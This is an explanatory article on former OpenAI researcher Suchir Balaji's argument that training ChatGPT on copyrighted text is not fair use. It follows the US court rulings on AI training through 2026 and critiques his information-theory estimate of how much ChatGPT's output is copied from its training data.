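# Suchir Balaji's fair-use critique of OpenAI and its use in the AI whistleblower debate

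## Who Suchir Balaji was and what he said in October 2024

Suchir Balaji (1998–2024) was an American artificial intelligence researcher who worked from 2020 to August 2024 at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. His work included gathering and organising the text used to train GPT-4, one of the language models behind ChatGPT. On 23 October 2024 The New York Times published interviews in which he accused OpenAI of breaking US copyright law. The same day he posted an essay on his website explaining why he doubted the company could rely on fair use, the legal defence that permits some copying of protected works without permission. He died the following month, aged 26, and San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, as O'Brien reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI whistleblower found dead at home aged 26* (2024).

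### His work at OpenAI

Balaji interned at OpenAI in the summer of 2018 while studying computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, recruited him for a full-time job straight out of college, according to Garfinkle and Schwartz's (2025) Fortune profile, *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*.

One of his first projects was WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that could look things up online. The model received a question and a text summary of the web page it was on, and it responded with commands to run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). When it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer with references. The team collected about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task and about 21,500 human judgments of which of two answers was better.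 It trained its models on most of this data and kept the rest for evaluation. Balaji was one of three lead authors credited with equal contributions, and Schulman wrote after his death that the project "wouldn't have succeeded without him."

Most of WebGPT's questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In one of the team's tests, readers preferred the model's answer to the forum's top-voted one 69% of the time. Balaji had thus helped build a system that competed with forum answers nearly three years before he argued that ChatGPT takes readers away from sites where people answer each other's questions. The project also gave him practice in training models on human preferences, a technique that matters to the mathematical part of his essay.

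He then worked on the data for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) credits him among 36 people under "Data" for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of text. It also lists him among the staff who monitored the training run. He contributed to the data work but did not lead it, as colleagues held the titles of dataset lead and dataset manager. Few people outside that group could say much about what GPT-4 learned from. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an openly documented training corpus, summarizes OpenAI's disclosures: the data came from the internet and third-party providers, most of it was in English and dated from before September 2021, and a set of mathematics problems made up a tiny fraction. OpenAI gave no total size or list of sources.

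At the time, Balaji saw no legal problem with this. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told the Times. Meyer (2024) quoted the remark the next day in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Harrison Dupré wrote in *OpenAI Whistleblower Disgusted That His Job Was to Vacuum Up Copyrighted Data* that Balaji's view began to change after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the models became the basis of a commercial product. O'Brien adds that Balaji was later influenced by the lawsuits that newspapers and novelists brought against AI companies, and by the turmoil of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back.

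He told the Associated Press that he had a "bag of issues" with OpenAI, including its products' tendency to state falsehoods, and that he had picked copyright because it was the one "actually possible to do something about." Friends who spoke to Garfinkle and Schwartz remembered him slowly becoming disillusioned with the company's commercial turn and its approach to research, but did not remember him raising copyright. The account of how he changed his mind about copyright is therefore mostly his own. He left in August 2024, and he told the Times that anyone who shared his beliefs would "have to just leave the company."

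### Fair use, and why training needs it

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who may reproduce it. To train a language model, a company first copies text by downloading and storing it, then runs it through the model while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its next-word predictions. As Meyer points out, the finished model probably does not hold whole copies of that text and rarely produces close copies of it. The lawsuits mostly target the initial copying.

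Hardly anyone disputes that this copying happens. Charlesworth (2025), a critic of the AI companies, notes in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use* that defenders of fair use acknowledge the copying but maintain that the machine learns only uncopyrightable information from the works. OpenAI has said that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials," in a statement that the programmer Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. The dispute is over whether the copying is infringement or fair use. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, counted more than forty lawsuits against AI companies and called this "the only question that really matters" in them.

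The rule is in section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. Congress named some purposes for which copying can be fair, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research, and told courts to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial uses fare worse here than nonprofit educational ones. A use with a further purpose or a different character from the original is called a transformative use, and it favours the copier. The classic example, which appears in IPWatchdog's *'Artificially Intelligent' Economics of Fair Use* (2025), is a book review: the reviewer quotes the book in order to assess it, which is a different purpose from the book's own.
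2. The nature of the original work. Copyright protects creative works such as novels more strongly than factual ones.
3. The amount taken, and how important that part is, in relation to the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh all four factors together, with no formula for how much each should count, so results are hard to predict. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, contrasts two recent Supreme Court decisions. The justices ruled that copying 11,500 lines of computer code was fair use, but that reusing a photograph in a work of art was not.

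Balaji's early assumption about research projects roughly matched the first factor, but it was somewhat more generous than the statute. Congress included research in its list of purposes, but a researcher who copies still has to pass the four-factor test. The first factor also explains why ChatGPT could change his mind even though the method of collecting data had not changed. A court can treat copying text to study language models differently from copying it to sell a chatbot, even if exactly the same thing is done to the text.

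In October 2024, no US court had yet ruled on how fair use applies to generative AI. When judges began to rule, they disagreed, as Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2025.

### The interviews and OpenAI's reply

In a series of interviews with Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the Times, Balaji made two charges. One was that OpenAI had broken the law by copying protected material to build a product that competes with that material. He granted that ChatGPT's outputs are not exact copies of its inputs, but called them "not fundamentally novel," a remark that also appears in PetaPixel's *Former OpenAI Employee Condemns the Company's Data Scraping Practices* (2024).

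Balaji's other charge was that chatbots were "destroying the commercial viability" of the people, businesses and internet services whose data had gone into them. Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Staffer Says the Company Is Breaking Copyright Law* quotes this passage from the Times article. "This is not a sustainable model for the internet ecosystem as a whole," he told Metz.

Balaji's charge that OpenAI infringed copyright is separate from his charge that its products harm the internet, though much of the coverage treated them as one. Either can be true without the other, because a lawful product can put a website out of business and a company can infringe copyright without drawing readers away from anyone. The charges overlap at the fourth factor, under which damage to the market for a copyrighted work counts against fair use. But a court considers the market for particular works, which is a narrower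 question than the health of the internet.

The distinction also helps explain why he said, "The only way out of all this is regulation." Regulation makes more sense as an answer to his economic complaint, which a court ruling on fair use might not resolve. It is a slightly odd answer to his legal complaint, because if existing law already forbids the practice, copyright holders could win in court. Bradley Hulbert, an intellectual property lawyer whom Metz also interviewed, likewise thought it was time for Congress to step in, because AI was changing so quickly.

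OpenAI replied that it trains its models on publicly available data in a way protected by fair use, related principles and long-accepted precedents. It called this principle "fair to creators, necessary for innovators, and critical for U.S. competitiveness." OpenAI claimed the defence without arguing any of the four factors. The data's public availability doesn't settle much either, because most text that anyone can read online is still under copyright. These gaps don't make the legal position weak, and Meyer notes that plenty of copyright lawyers thought a fair-use defence of AI training should succeed.

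The Times, which introduced Balaji to the public, stood to gain if he was right. It had sued OpenAI in December 2023, after talks about licensing its articles broke down, according to Fortune (2024). The suit alleged that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had used millions of Times articles to train a rival source of information, and the paper's lawyers soon named Balaji in a filing in the case. The Associated Press, by contrast, had an agreement that lets OpenAI use part of its text archive. When it interviewed him in late October, he told its reporter much the same thing about training on people's data and then competing with them: "I don't think you are able to do that legally."

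Ed Newton-Rex, head of audio at the image and music generation company Stability AI, had already made a similar argument when he resigned in November 2023. He said that generative models can produce works that compete with the copyrighted works used to train them. Such objections from insiders were rare, and Balaji knew his view was unpopular among AI researchers, who were used to taking data from the web.

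### The essay

In *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?*, Balaji (2024) applies the four fair-use factors to ChatGPT, starting with the market effect and the purpose of the use because he thinks those count most in practice. On the market, he cites a drop in traffic to a question-and-answer site for programmers and the licences that AI companies had bought for training data. On purpose, he argues that the harm comes mostly from ChatGPT producing substitutes for the originals. He deals briefly with the nature of the works, which varies across the internet, and leaves the amount taken until last because it is the most technical. A model trains on whole works but almost never outputs copies of them. Balaji argues that copyright protects an author's creative choices and not only the exact words, so one should estimate how much of the information in the training data reaches the output.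 He concludes that none of the four factors "seem to weigh in favor" of fair use.

His conclusion was more careful than the headlines suggested. He thought the evidence on two of the fair-use factors, market effect and purpose, weighed against OpenAI. He claimed less about the other two. He thought the nature of the works was unlikely to support fair use strongly, and that the amount taken "would not clearly support" it even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI. When he announced the essay on X, in a post that TechSpot reproduced, he said he was sceptical that fair use would be "a plausible defense for a lot of generative AI products," which also stops short of saying that OpenAI had certainly broken the law.

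Balaji acknowledges several limits to his analysis. Because fair use depends on the case, he writes, "no broad statement can be made" about generative AI as a whole. ChatGPT's training data "is not publicly known," so he cannot directly measure ChatGPT's effect on the market for that data and uses outside studies of what the effect might look like. He says he is not asserting that ChatGPT was trained on the particular websites he discusses, and he calls his estimate of the information carried over "pretty rough." He is less cautious in the last lines, where he says that similar arguments could be made about many other generative AI products. Presumably he meant that the same method could be used, but that someone would have to redo the analysis for each product.

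The remark about unknown training data is strange coming from someone who had helped collect it. Balaji may well have known whether the sites in his examples were in the dataset, but he did not say. The essay draws only on published research, court opinions, news about licensing deals and experiments that an outsider could run. Garfinkle and Schwartz likewise observe that his public statements in general disclosed no inside information that was not already known. His years at OpenAI are a good reason to trust his description of how such models are trained, but they add no special weight to his reading of copyright law, in which he had no training. The essay's case therefore depends on arguments that any reader can check.

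In Fortune, two intellectual property lawyers criticized Balaji's fair-use argument. Hulbert said it read like "the argument of a really smart non-lawyer" who had studied the subject without understanding it thoroughly. The other, who asked for anonymity, said it "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways." Fortune did not quote either lawyer on which step was wrong.

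## His argument that ChatGPT competes with its training data, and how courts have ruled since

Balaji assessed the fourth factor, the effect on the market, by looking for websites that had lost readers or money once people could ask a chatbot instead. His main example is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

### The lost traffic

His figure of about 12% comes from Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. They used daily visitor estimates for the 1,000 most popular websites from September 2022 to March 2023. To estimate Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022, they used a weighted mix of other websites whose traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's until then. After the release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer visitors a day than this mix predicted, a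 drop of roughly 12% of its earlier traffic.

The researchers also found markedly fewer questions under the 50 most popular topic tags than in the same months a year earlier. The same comparison for programming forums on Reddit found no decline. Balaji mentions this, but he writes of "website activity" on Reddit. The researchers counted only posts there, so they did not show that Reddit kept its readers. They think its contributors stayed because those forums are more sociable. The result is a little awkward for Balaji's argument because AI companies valued Reddit's text enough to license it, yet ChatGPT did not visibly drive its contributors away.

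*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25%, rather than 12%, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. It found that experienced and inexperienced contributors both posted less, whereas Burtch and colleagues found the decline concentrated among newcomers. Stack Overflow was already shrinking before ChatGPT. *The more I think about this*, a newsletter post on AI and copyright, cites figures that put its traffic down by an average of 6% year on year in every month since January 2022. The comparison with other websites should correct for a gradual decline like that, but three months of earlier data is not much to go on. ChatGPT probably added to the existing decline, but how much is uncertain.

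Stack Overflow conceded that first-time coders might visit less often, but predicted that AI would eventually bring it more programmers. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow traffic collapses as AI tools reshape how developers code* later described the decline as a collapse. The article also reports that 46% of developers distrust the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trust it, so a chatbot can evidently draw people away from a site without gaining their trust.

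Even a precise estimate of the drop would not show that copying caused it, because the researchers measured the effect of ChatGPT's release, while the fourth factor concerns the effect of copying a work. If OpenAI had left Stack Overflow out of the training data, ChatGPT could still have learned much of its programming from manuals, textbooks and public code, and might have drawn away many of the same visitors. The one piece of evidence Burtch and colleagues have on this is that the drop in questions tended to be larger for programming languages with more public projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and more subscribers on Reddit. That is consistent with more training data causing a larger drop, but both numbers also track a language's popularity, and neither measures Stack Overflow's own text. The link between copying and the drop is weaker still for any single answer, since leaving one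 answer out of the training data would almost certainly change nothing.

It is also unclear who lost from the fall in Stack Overflow's traffic. The company earns money from visits, so the fall hurts it, but the copyright in the answers belongs to the contributors, who were never paid for visits. They let anyone reuse their answers, even commercially, as long as the reuser gives credit and shares adaptations on the same terms.

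Balaji's other example, the homework-help company Chegg, has a similar problem. Its shares dropped 40% by his figure, or 48% by the newsletter's, after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its business. The drop reflected investors' guesses about the whole company's future earnings, so it is hard to infer the value of any one text from it. But Balaji claims only that there "clearly can be market effects," and the evidence supports that.

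### Substitutes for what?

Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) points out that a use can wipe out the market for a work and still be fair. For instance, the Supreme Court has accepted that a parody can be fair even if it kills demand for the original. Balaji recognized this, giving the example of a critic whose review puts people off a book. He therefore uses the first factor, purpose, to ask whether a market shrank because readers lost interest in the originals or because ChatGPT gave them a substitute.

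He draws the distinction from three cases. In Folsom v. Marsh (1841), the defendant had copied parts of a work on George Washington into his own version. The judge contrasted a reviewer who quotes a book to criticise it with one who quotes so much that people read the review instead. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), an appeals court let Google scan whole libraries to build a search tool, partly because the snippets it showed were no real substitute for the books. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against licensing a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine, because the photograph Warhol had worked from served much the same purpose. The justices tied the first factor to substitution, a link that Balaji's argument depends on.

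AI companies replied that they do not offer a direct substitute in the same market, according to a passage from the Times article that a blogger reposted in *Fair Use* (2024). Balaji thinks it "pretty obvious" that they do. His example is a question that puzzles many new programmers: why does a computer add 0.1 and 0.2 and get 0.30000000000000004?

Computers usually store numbers like 0.1 in binary, with 53 significant digits. One-tenth has no finite binary form, just as one-third has no finite decimal form, so the machine stores the nearest number it can, which is slightly too large. The same happens with 0.2. The rounded sum of the two is just above the number the machine uses for 0.3, and the error appears in the seventeenth decimal place. Balaji compares ChatGPT's explanation with one from Stack Overflow. The wording differs, but someone who has read either no longer needs the other.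 He adds that substitution is a matter of degree, because a reader could also work out the answer, with more effort, from a general account of floating-point numbers.

The example is convincing about substitution. But the two explanations share only arithmetic, which nobody can own. Copyright would cover a contributor's particular way of explaining it, such as an original analogy. If serving the same purpose were enough for infringement, a programmer who learned the answer on Stack Overflow and explained it in her own words on a blog would also be infringing, yet what she did is plainly legal.

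The Google decision contains a close parallel. The judges imagined a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds it in a snippet. The author may lose a sale because the student no longer needs the book, but the judges did not count this as harm under copyright, because the year is a fact. Balaji quotes a sentence from their opinion about substitutes for the "protected aspects" of the books, but he does not address those two words. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag (2024) also treats the distinction between facts and expression as central to fair use, arguing that copying is much easier to defend when it does not deliver an author's original expression to a new audience.

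The two lawyers who dismissed in Fortune the essay's reasoning may have had this in mind, since it is the widest gap between Balaji's argument and the case law he relies on. Hulbert, one of the two, told Garfinkle and Schwartz that the Times would probably have used Balaji's testimony "for color" before a jury, which suggests he did not expect the legal argument to depend on it.

Some legal scholars reach Balaji's conclusion with a different argument. Charlesworth, for example, rejects fair use for AI training by disputing the claim that models learn only uncopyrightable information. If she is right, the objection from shared facts is much weaker, and it matters less that Balaji didn't address it.

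Balaji expected the second fair-use factor, the nature of the work, to help OpenAI little, because most writing online has some copyright protection. He is right about novels, but an explanation of floating-point arithmetic is mostly factual, and copyright protects factual writing least. His best evidence that ChatGPT substitutes for its training data concerns this kind of writing, and he offers no evidence that ChatGPT replaces novels.

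### Lost licence fees

Balaji also argues that once a market for training licences exists, anyone who trains without a licence deprives the copyright holder of income, even if the copyright holder loses no readers. AI developers had bought licences to train on data from Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press, News Corp and others. He finds it "unclear" why they would do so if training were fair use, but sets the point aside. He is right to, because a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get data in a convenient form.

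Counting unpaid licensing fees as market harm is circular, because a copyright holder is owed a fee only if the use is not fair, which is what the court is trying to decide. By the same reasoning, a critic who quotes a novel without paying would harm the market for permission to quote. Courts have tried to limit this problem by counting lost fees only in markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop, a test from a 1994 case about an oil company that photocopied journal articles. The deals on Balaji's list would help a publisher show that such a market exists, but they would help much less if the judge had already decided that training was transformative.

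Judges have disagreed. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used a rival's legal summaries to train a search engine. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, this was the first US decision on fair use and AI training data. It was also a reversal for Bibas, who in 2023 had largely declined to decide the case without a trial. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reports that he found harm to a potential market for AI training data sufficient, whether or not the owner had used the data to train its own tools. Four months later, two judges in California rejected claims for lost training fees.

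### Two judges on competing books

In the California cases, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, book authors sued the developers of the Claude and Llama models. The rulings came two days apart in June 2025, and both companies won on training. *Training on Trial* (Bruni, 2026) notes that the judges agreed that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but disagreed about pirated copies and parts of the market-harm analysis.

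In Bartz, Judge William Alsup treated the training itself as the use to be assessed, and he called language models "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes." Copyhype's *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a use is legally transformative only when it relates back to the original work, as a review does. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, but they objected that it would produce a flood of competing ones. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Those children may grow up to write rival books, and copyright does not protect authors from that competition. He also held that the plaintiffs had no right to a market in training licences. Under his reasoning, almost all of Balaji's argument fails.

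Judge Vince Chhabria's view in Kadrey was much closer to Balaji's. He thought the school comparison a poor one, because a single person with a language model can produce vast numbers of competing works with little effort. Under a theory called market dilution, these cheap substitutes could reduce sales of the books the model had learned from, even if no output resembled any of them. Chhabria expected ordinary magazine articles to be more vulnerable to this than a celebrated biography, and he thought the theory would often defeat a fair-use defence. But the plaintiffs had barely argued it and offered no meaningful evidence for it, so Meta won. Like Alsup, he refused to count lost training fees, in his case because counting them would be circular.

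The dilution theory would address the weakness in the floating-point example. A copyright holder would only need to prove that copying had helped create a product whose outputs took the original's buyers, even if ChatGPT's answer contained no protected expression. Balaji did not use the term, and he focused on one answer replacing another, while Chhabria emphasized the volume of outputs. Both still thought that an output with none of the original's wording could be a harmful substitute. But Chhabria wanted evidence about the plaintiffs' own works, so a fall in visits to a website would probably not have satisfied him.

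The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had endorsed the dilution theory a month earlier, in a draft report of May 2025. It also accepted lost licence fees as a harm where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The Office expected some uses of works in training to be fair and others not. It was most doubtful about commercial models whose outputs compete with the works they were trained on, especially if the developer had obtained those works illegally.

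The Copyright Office's opinion does not bind judges. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs* objected that the Office had confused training a model with using one to make similar works, and that no court had endorsed its theory of market harm. Chhabria's opinion soon weakened the second objection, though he did not need the theory to decide the case, which Meta won.

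Bruni argues that AI training upsets the usual relationship between the first and fourth factors. Normally a transformative use is unlikely to replace the original, because it does something different. But a language model can be very different from a book and still produce things that people buy instead of books. Balaji avoided this problem by deciding both factors by whether the output is a substitute, while Alsup gave the technology's novelty heavy weight under the first. Neither approach is entirely satisfying. Chhabria accepted that training is transformative and then examined the market closely, which seems the most natural fit with a four-factor test.

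Anthropic's later settlement has little bearing on any of this, because it resolved piracy claims and Balaji's essay does not discuss piracy. Alsup had held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's building a permanent library of pirated books, whatever it did with them afterwards. Chhabria, by contrast, considered Meta's downloads from pirate sites together with the training they were for. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026).

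### Thomson Reuters v. Ross on appeal

Ross Intelligence appealed Bibas's ruling and lost on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this was the first decision by a US appeals court on copying for AI training.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with relevant passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded by relevance, and used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Ross advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law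 firms switched. The court held that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from judicial opinions, which anyone is free to copy. By Brinsa's account, the judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use from displaying headnotes to lawyers. But they judged it by its ultimate purpose, which was to help people find relevant law, the same purpose as Westlaw's. They called the copying "minimally transformative, at best." On market effect, they found against Ross because it was building a substitute in Westlaw's market.

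The ruling considerably supports Balaji's reasoning. He too had looked beyond training to how people use the finished product, and had argued that a substitute need not contain the original's words. The ruling also makes the objection about facts look less decisive, because Ross lost even though the judges counted the largely factual nature of the headnotes slightly in its favour.

ChatGPT is a harder case. Ross copied from one competitor to take its customers, whereas OpenAI drew on an enormous range of sources, many of which it has no plan to replace. Ross's software also generated no text of its own, and Montgomery-Reeves made clear that it was not generative AI. Bibas had included the same caveat in his 2025 ruling, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted at the time.

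The judges also faulted Ross for copying headnotes out of convenience when it could have used some ten million free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," they wrote. OpenAI can at least argue necessity, since it maintains that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted text. Its licensing deals weaken that argument somewhat, because they show that it can pay for part of what it needs, though not that it could pay for everything.

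Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, titled his response to the decision *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger could also matter for Stack Overflow answers, because there are a limited number of ways to explain briefly why 0.1 and 0.2 do not add up to 0.3 in floating-point arithmetic.

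Copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The obvious place to test it is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors and news publishers, including the Times. That litigation was still pending in November 2026, as Authors Alliance reported that month in "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation". It is in a federal court in New York, which must follow the Second Circuit rather than the Third. The Second Circuit decided both the Google Books case, with its example of the student and Roosevelt's polio, and the 1994 photocopying case on lost licence fees.

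## His estimate of how much of ChatGPT's output comes from its training data

The third fair-use factor, the amount taken, counts against OpenAI if it refers to the whole works copied for training, but could count in its favour if it refers to ChatGPT's outputs. Balaji thought the second reading was too generous, because if copyright covered only an author's exact words, anyone could avoid it by making a few small changes. He thought copyright protects an author's choices, and gave the example of a collage artist, who gets no copyright in the pictures she cuts up but does get one in how she arranges them. A novelist likewise arranges existing words. Balaji proposed using information theory, the mathematical study of how much information a message contains, to count such choices and estimate how many of them reach ChatGPT's output.

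### Counting choices in bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as a coin toss. A choice among four equally likely options is worth two bits, since two coin tosses can settle it. When some options are more likely than others, the outcome is easier to guess and carries less information on average. This average is called the entropy, written H. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, English would have an entropy of about 4.75 bits per character. Real English is far more predictable, and Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated its entropy at roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

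Suppose an author ends a story by deciding whether the hero wins or loses and whether the sun shines or it rains, with all four combinations equally likely. The original, X, has an entropy of 2 bits. A second writer keeps the hero's fate but tosses a coin for the weather. Her version, Y, also has an entropy of 2 bits for someone who hasn't read the original. Someone who has read it knows the hero's fate and is unsure only about the weather, so 1 bit of uncertainty is left. This is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X). The drop from 2 bits to 1 is the mutual information, or how much one story tells you about the other:

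I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Balaji divides this by the entropy of the original and calls the result relative mutual information, or RMI:

RMI = I(X;Y) / H(X)

In the example the RMI is 1/2, so the second writer took half of the first one's choices.

For ChatGPT, X is the training dataset and Y is a collection of outputs. H(Y|X) is fairly easy to estimate, because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the entropy can be calculated from those probabilities. H(X) is hard to estimate but not hopeless. H(Y) can't feasibly be estimated, since it is the entropy of the outputs across every training dataset OpenAI might have used.

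Balaji gets round this by assuming that H(Y) is at least as large as H(X). A model that fits its training text perfectly would match the text's entropy, he reasons, and so would one that memorizes it, while a poorly fitted model may add noise. Putting H(X) in place of H(Y) then gives a minimum:

RMI ≥ 1 − H(Y|X) / H(X)

On this formula, the less random a model's outputs are, the more of their information must have come from the training data.

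### Shakespeare and ChatGPT

Balaji first tried the idea on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He trained it further on some of Shakespeare's works and prompted it with "First Citizen:", the speaker who opens *Coriolanus*. After one pass through the text, the model's continuations were new, incoherent and high in entropy. After five passes, it mixed memorized text with new text. After ten, it reproduced the opening of the play.

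The experiment supports his view that copying is a matter of degree, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Repetition is a well-known cause of memorization, and ten passes over a small set of plays is a lot of repetition. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) cites research on a model similar to GPT-2 in which removing duplicates from the training data cut measured memorization from about 1% to 0.1%. The samples were also easy to misread. Bernoff, in the blog post *Suchir Balaji asks*, took them to show that models can "cough up" nearly complete copies. That describes the ten-pass sample, but Balaji designed RMI to also count information that reappears in new wording.

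Balaji then ran a few queries on ChatGPT and estimated that 73% to 94% of the outputs "correspond to information in the training dataset." At 0.95 bits per character, the midpoint of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3, those percentages imply output entropies of about 0.26 and 0.06 bits per character: 1 − 0.26/0.95 is 73%, and 1 − 0.06/0.95 is 94%. Using the midpoint mainly affects the lower figure, which would be about 57% at 0.6 bits and 80% at 1.3. The upper figure would only vary between about 90% and 96%. Uncertainty about the entropy of English therefore barely weakens Balaji's conclusion, which was just that the amount taken is "non-trivial," but the assumption about H(Y) is a bigger problem.

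Balaji thought ChatGPT's outputs were so predictable mainly because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He knew this technique, which adjusts a model towards the answers people prefer, from WebGPT. One aim of the technique is to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models often produce when random sampling picks an unlikely word. He notes that a model with zero entropy could easily avoid hallucinating, but would basically be a database of its training text. He concedes that his estimate of 73% to 94% could be too high if the technique makes H(Y) smaller than H(X).

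### Why a predictable answer need not be a copied one

Feedback training probably lowers H(Y) as well as H(Y|X). Human judges are likely to reward much the same clear and polite style whatever text a model first learned from, which would make outputs more alike across all possible training datasets. Balaji leaves the fall in H(Y) out of his formula and counts the whole fall in H(Y|X) as information taken from the training data. Feedback training, which he uses to explain ChatGPT's low entropy, is therefore also a good reason to distrust his percentages.

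Adding a third writer to the example of the two storytellers shows how large the error can be. She has never seen the original and ends every story with the hero winning in sunshine. Her endings have zero entropy, so the formula gives 1 − 0/2, or 100%, although she took nothing from the original. The assumption fails because H(Y) is zero while H(X) is 2 bits.

The same thing happens whenever a question has one right answer. Any competent model will name Paris as the capital of France, so knowing which texts it learned from would barely help you predict the reply. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) make the related point that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before.

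Jokes support Balaji's argument better. There are countless possible jokes, so a model that keeps telling the same few probably learned them somewhere. He wrote that ChatGPT's jokes were "all memorized," because it produced them almost deterministically. That is plausible for old jokes, but feedback training could also make a model repeat a joke that wasn't in its training data. One would have to search that data to tell whether a joke was memorized.

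The estimate also depends on how randomly the model picks each token, a setting unrelated to training. If whoever runs the model sets it to always pick the most likely next token, H(Y|X) is zero for any prompt, and the formula gives 100% even for a poem unlike anything in the dataset. Less randomness may make the output somewhat closer to the training data, but it does not make a new poem a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann similarly point out that changing the randomness affects how much memorized text a model outputs, but not how much it has memorized.

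Another problem is that Balaji defines RMI as a share of the information in the original but reports it as a share of the output. The algebra allows this because, under his assumption, the same minimum applies to both, but 73% is impossible as a share of the original. A model's outputs cannot reveal more about its training data than the model contains, and models are much smaller than their datasets. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of about 32 gigabytes trained on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four characters per token and 0.95 bits per character, that text holds about 57 trillion bits of information. The model file can hold about 256 billion bits, less than 0.5% of that.

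The difference matters because the third fair-use factor concerns how much of the original work was used. A two-sentence reply could come entirely from one novel and still contain almost none of it.

### One work at a time

Courts also consider how much a defendant took from a particular work, whereas Balaji's measure pools the whole dataset. A high figure could mean that ChatGPT took a lot from one author or a little from each of a million authors. The measure also counts grammar, spelling and facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

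His premise that copyright protects the sum of an author's choices is too broad for the same reason. A telephone directory contains a lot of information, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that an ordinary alphabetical one is not original enough for copyright. Conversely, Cooper and Grimmelmann mention a court that found the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright. Counting bits would wrongly suggest that the directory is protected and that the mug does not infringe.

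Scheffler, Tromer and Varia had already proposed an information-based measure that deals with some of this in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022). It compares a single original with a single suspected copy. A court first decides which parts of the original copyright protects. The plaintiff then supplies a computer program that produces the suspected copy with access to the original, and the defendant supplies one that produces it without access to the protected parts. Each side wants its program to be short. If the defendant's program has to be much longer than the plaintiff's, the protected parts evidently contributed a lot to the suspected copy.

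The three researchers considered mutual information but rejected it because it applies to random variables. Using it on an actual book means inventing probabilities for books that nobody wrote, an exercise with "little connection to copyright law." Balaji's H(Y) has the same problem because it depends on training datasets that never existed. The researchers' own method does not cover fair use, and Cooper and Grimmelmann consider it infeasible in practice. But unlike Balaji's calculation, it filters out unprotected material before measuring anything.

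### What researchers have measured

Cooper and Grimmelmann's concept of memorization is much narrower than RMI. They define a model as having memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. In examples from the Times's complaint against OpenAI, GPT-4 was given the beginning of an article and continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered differences from the original.

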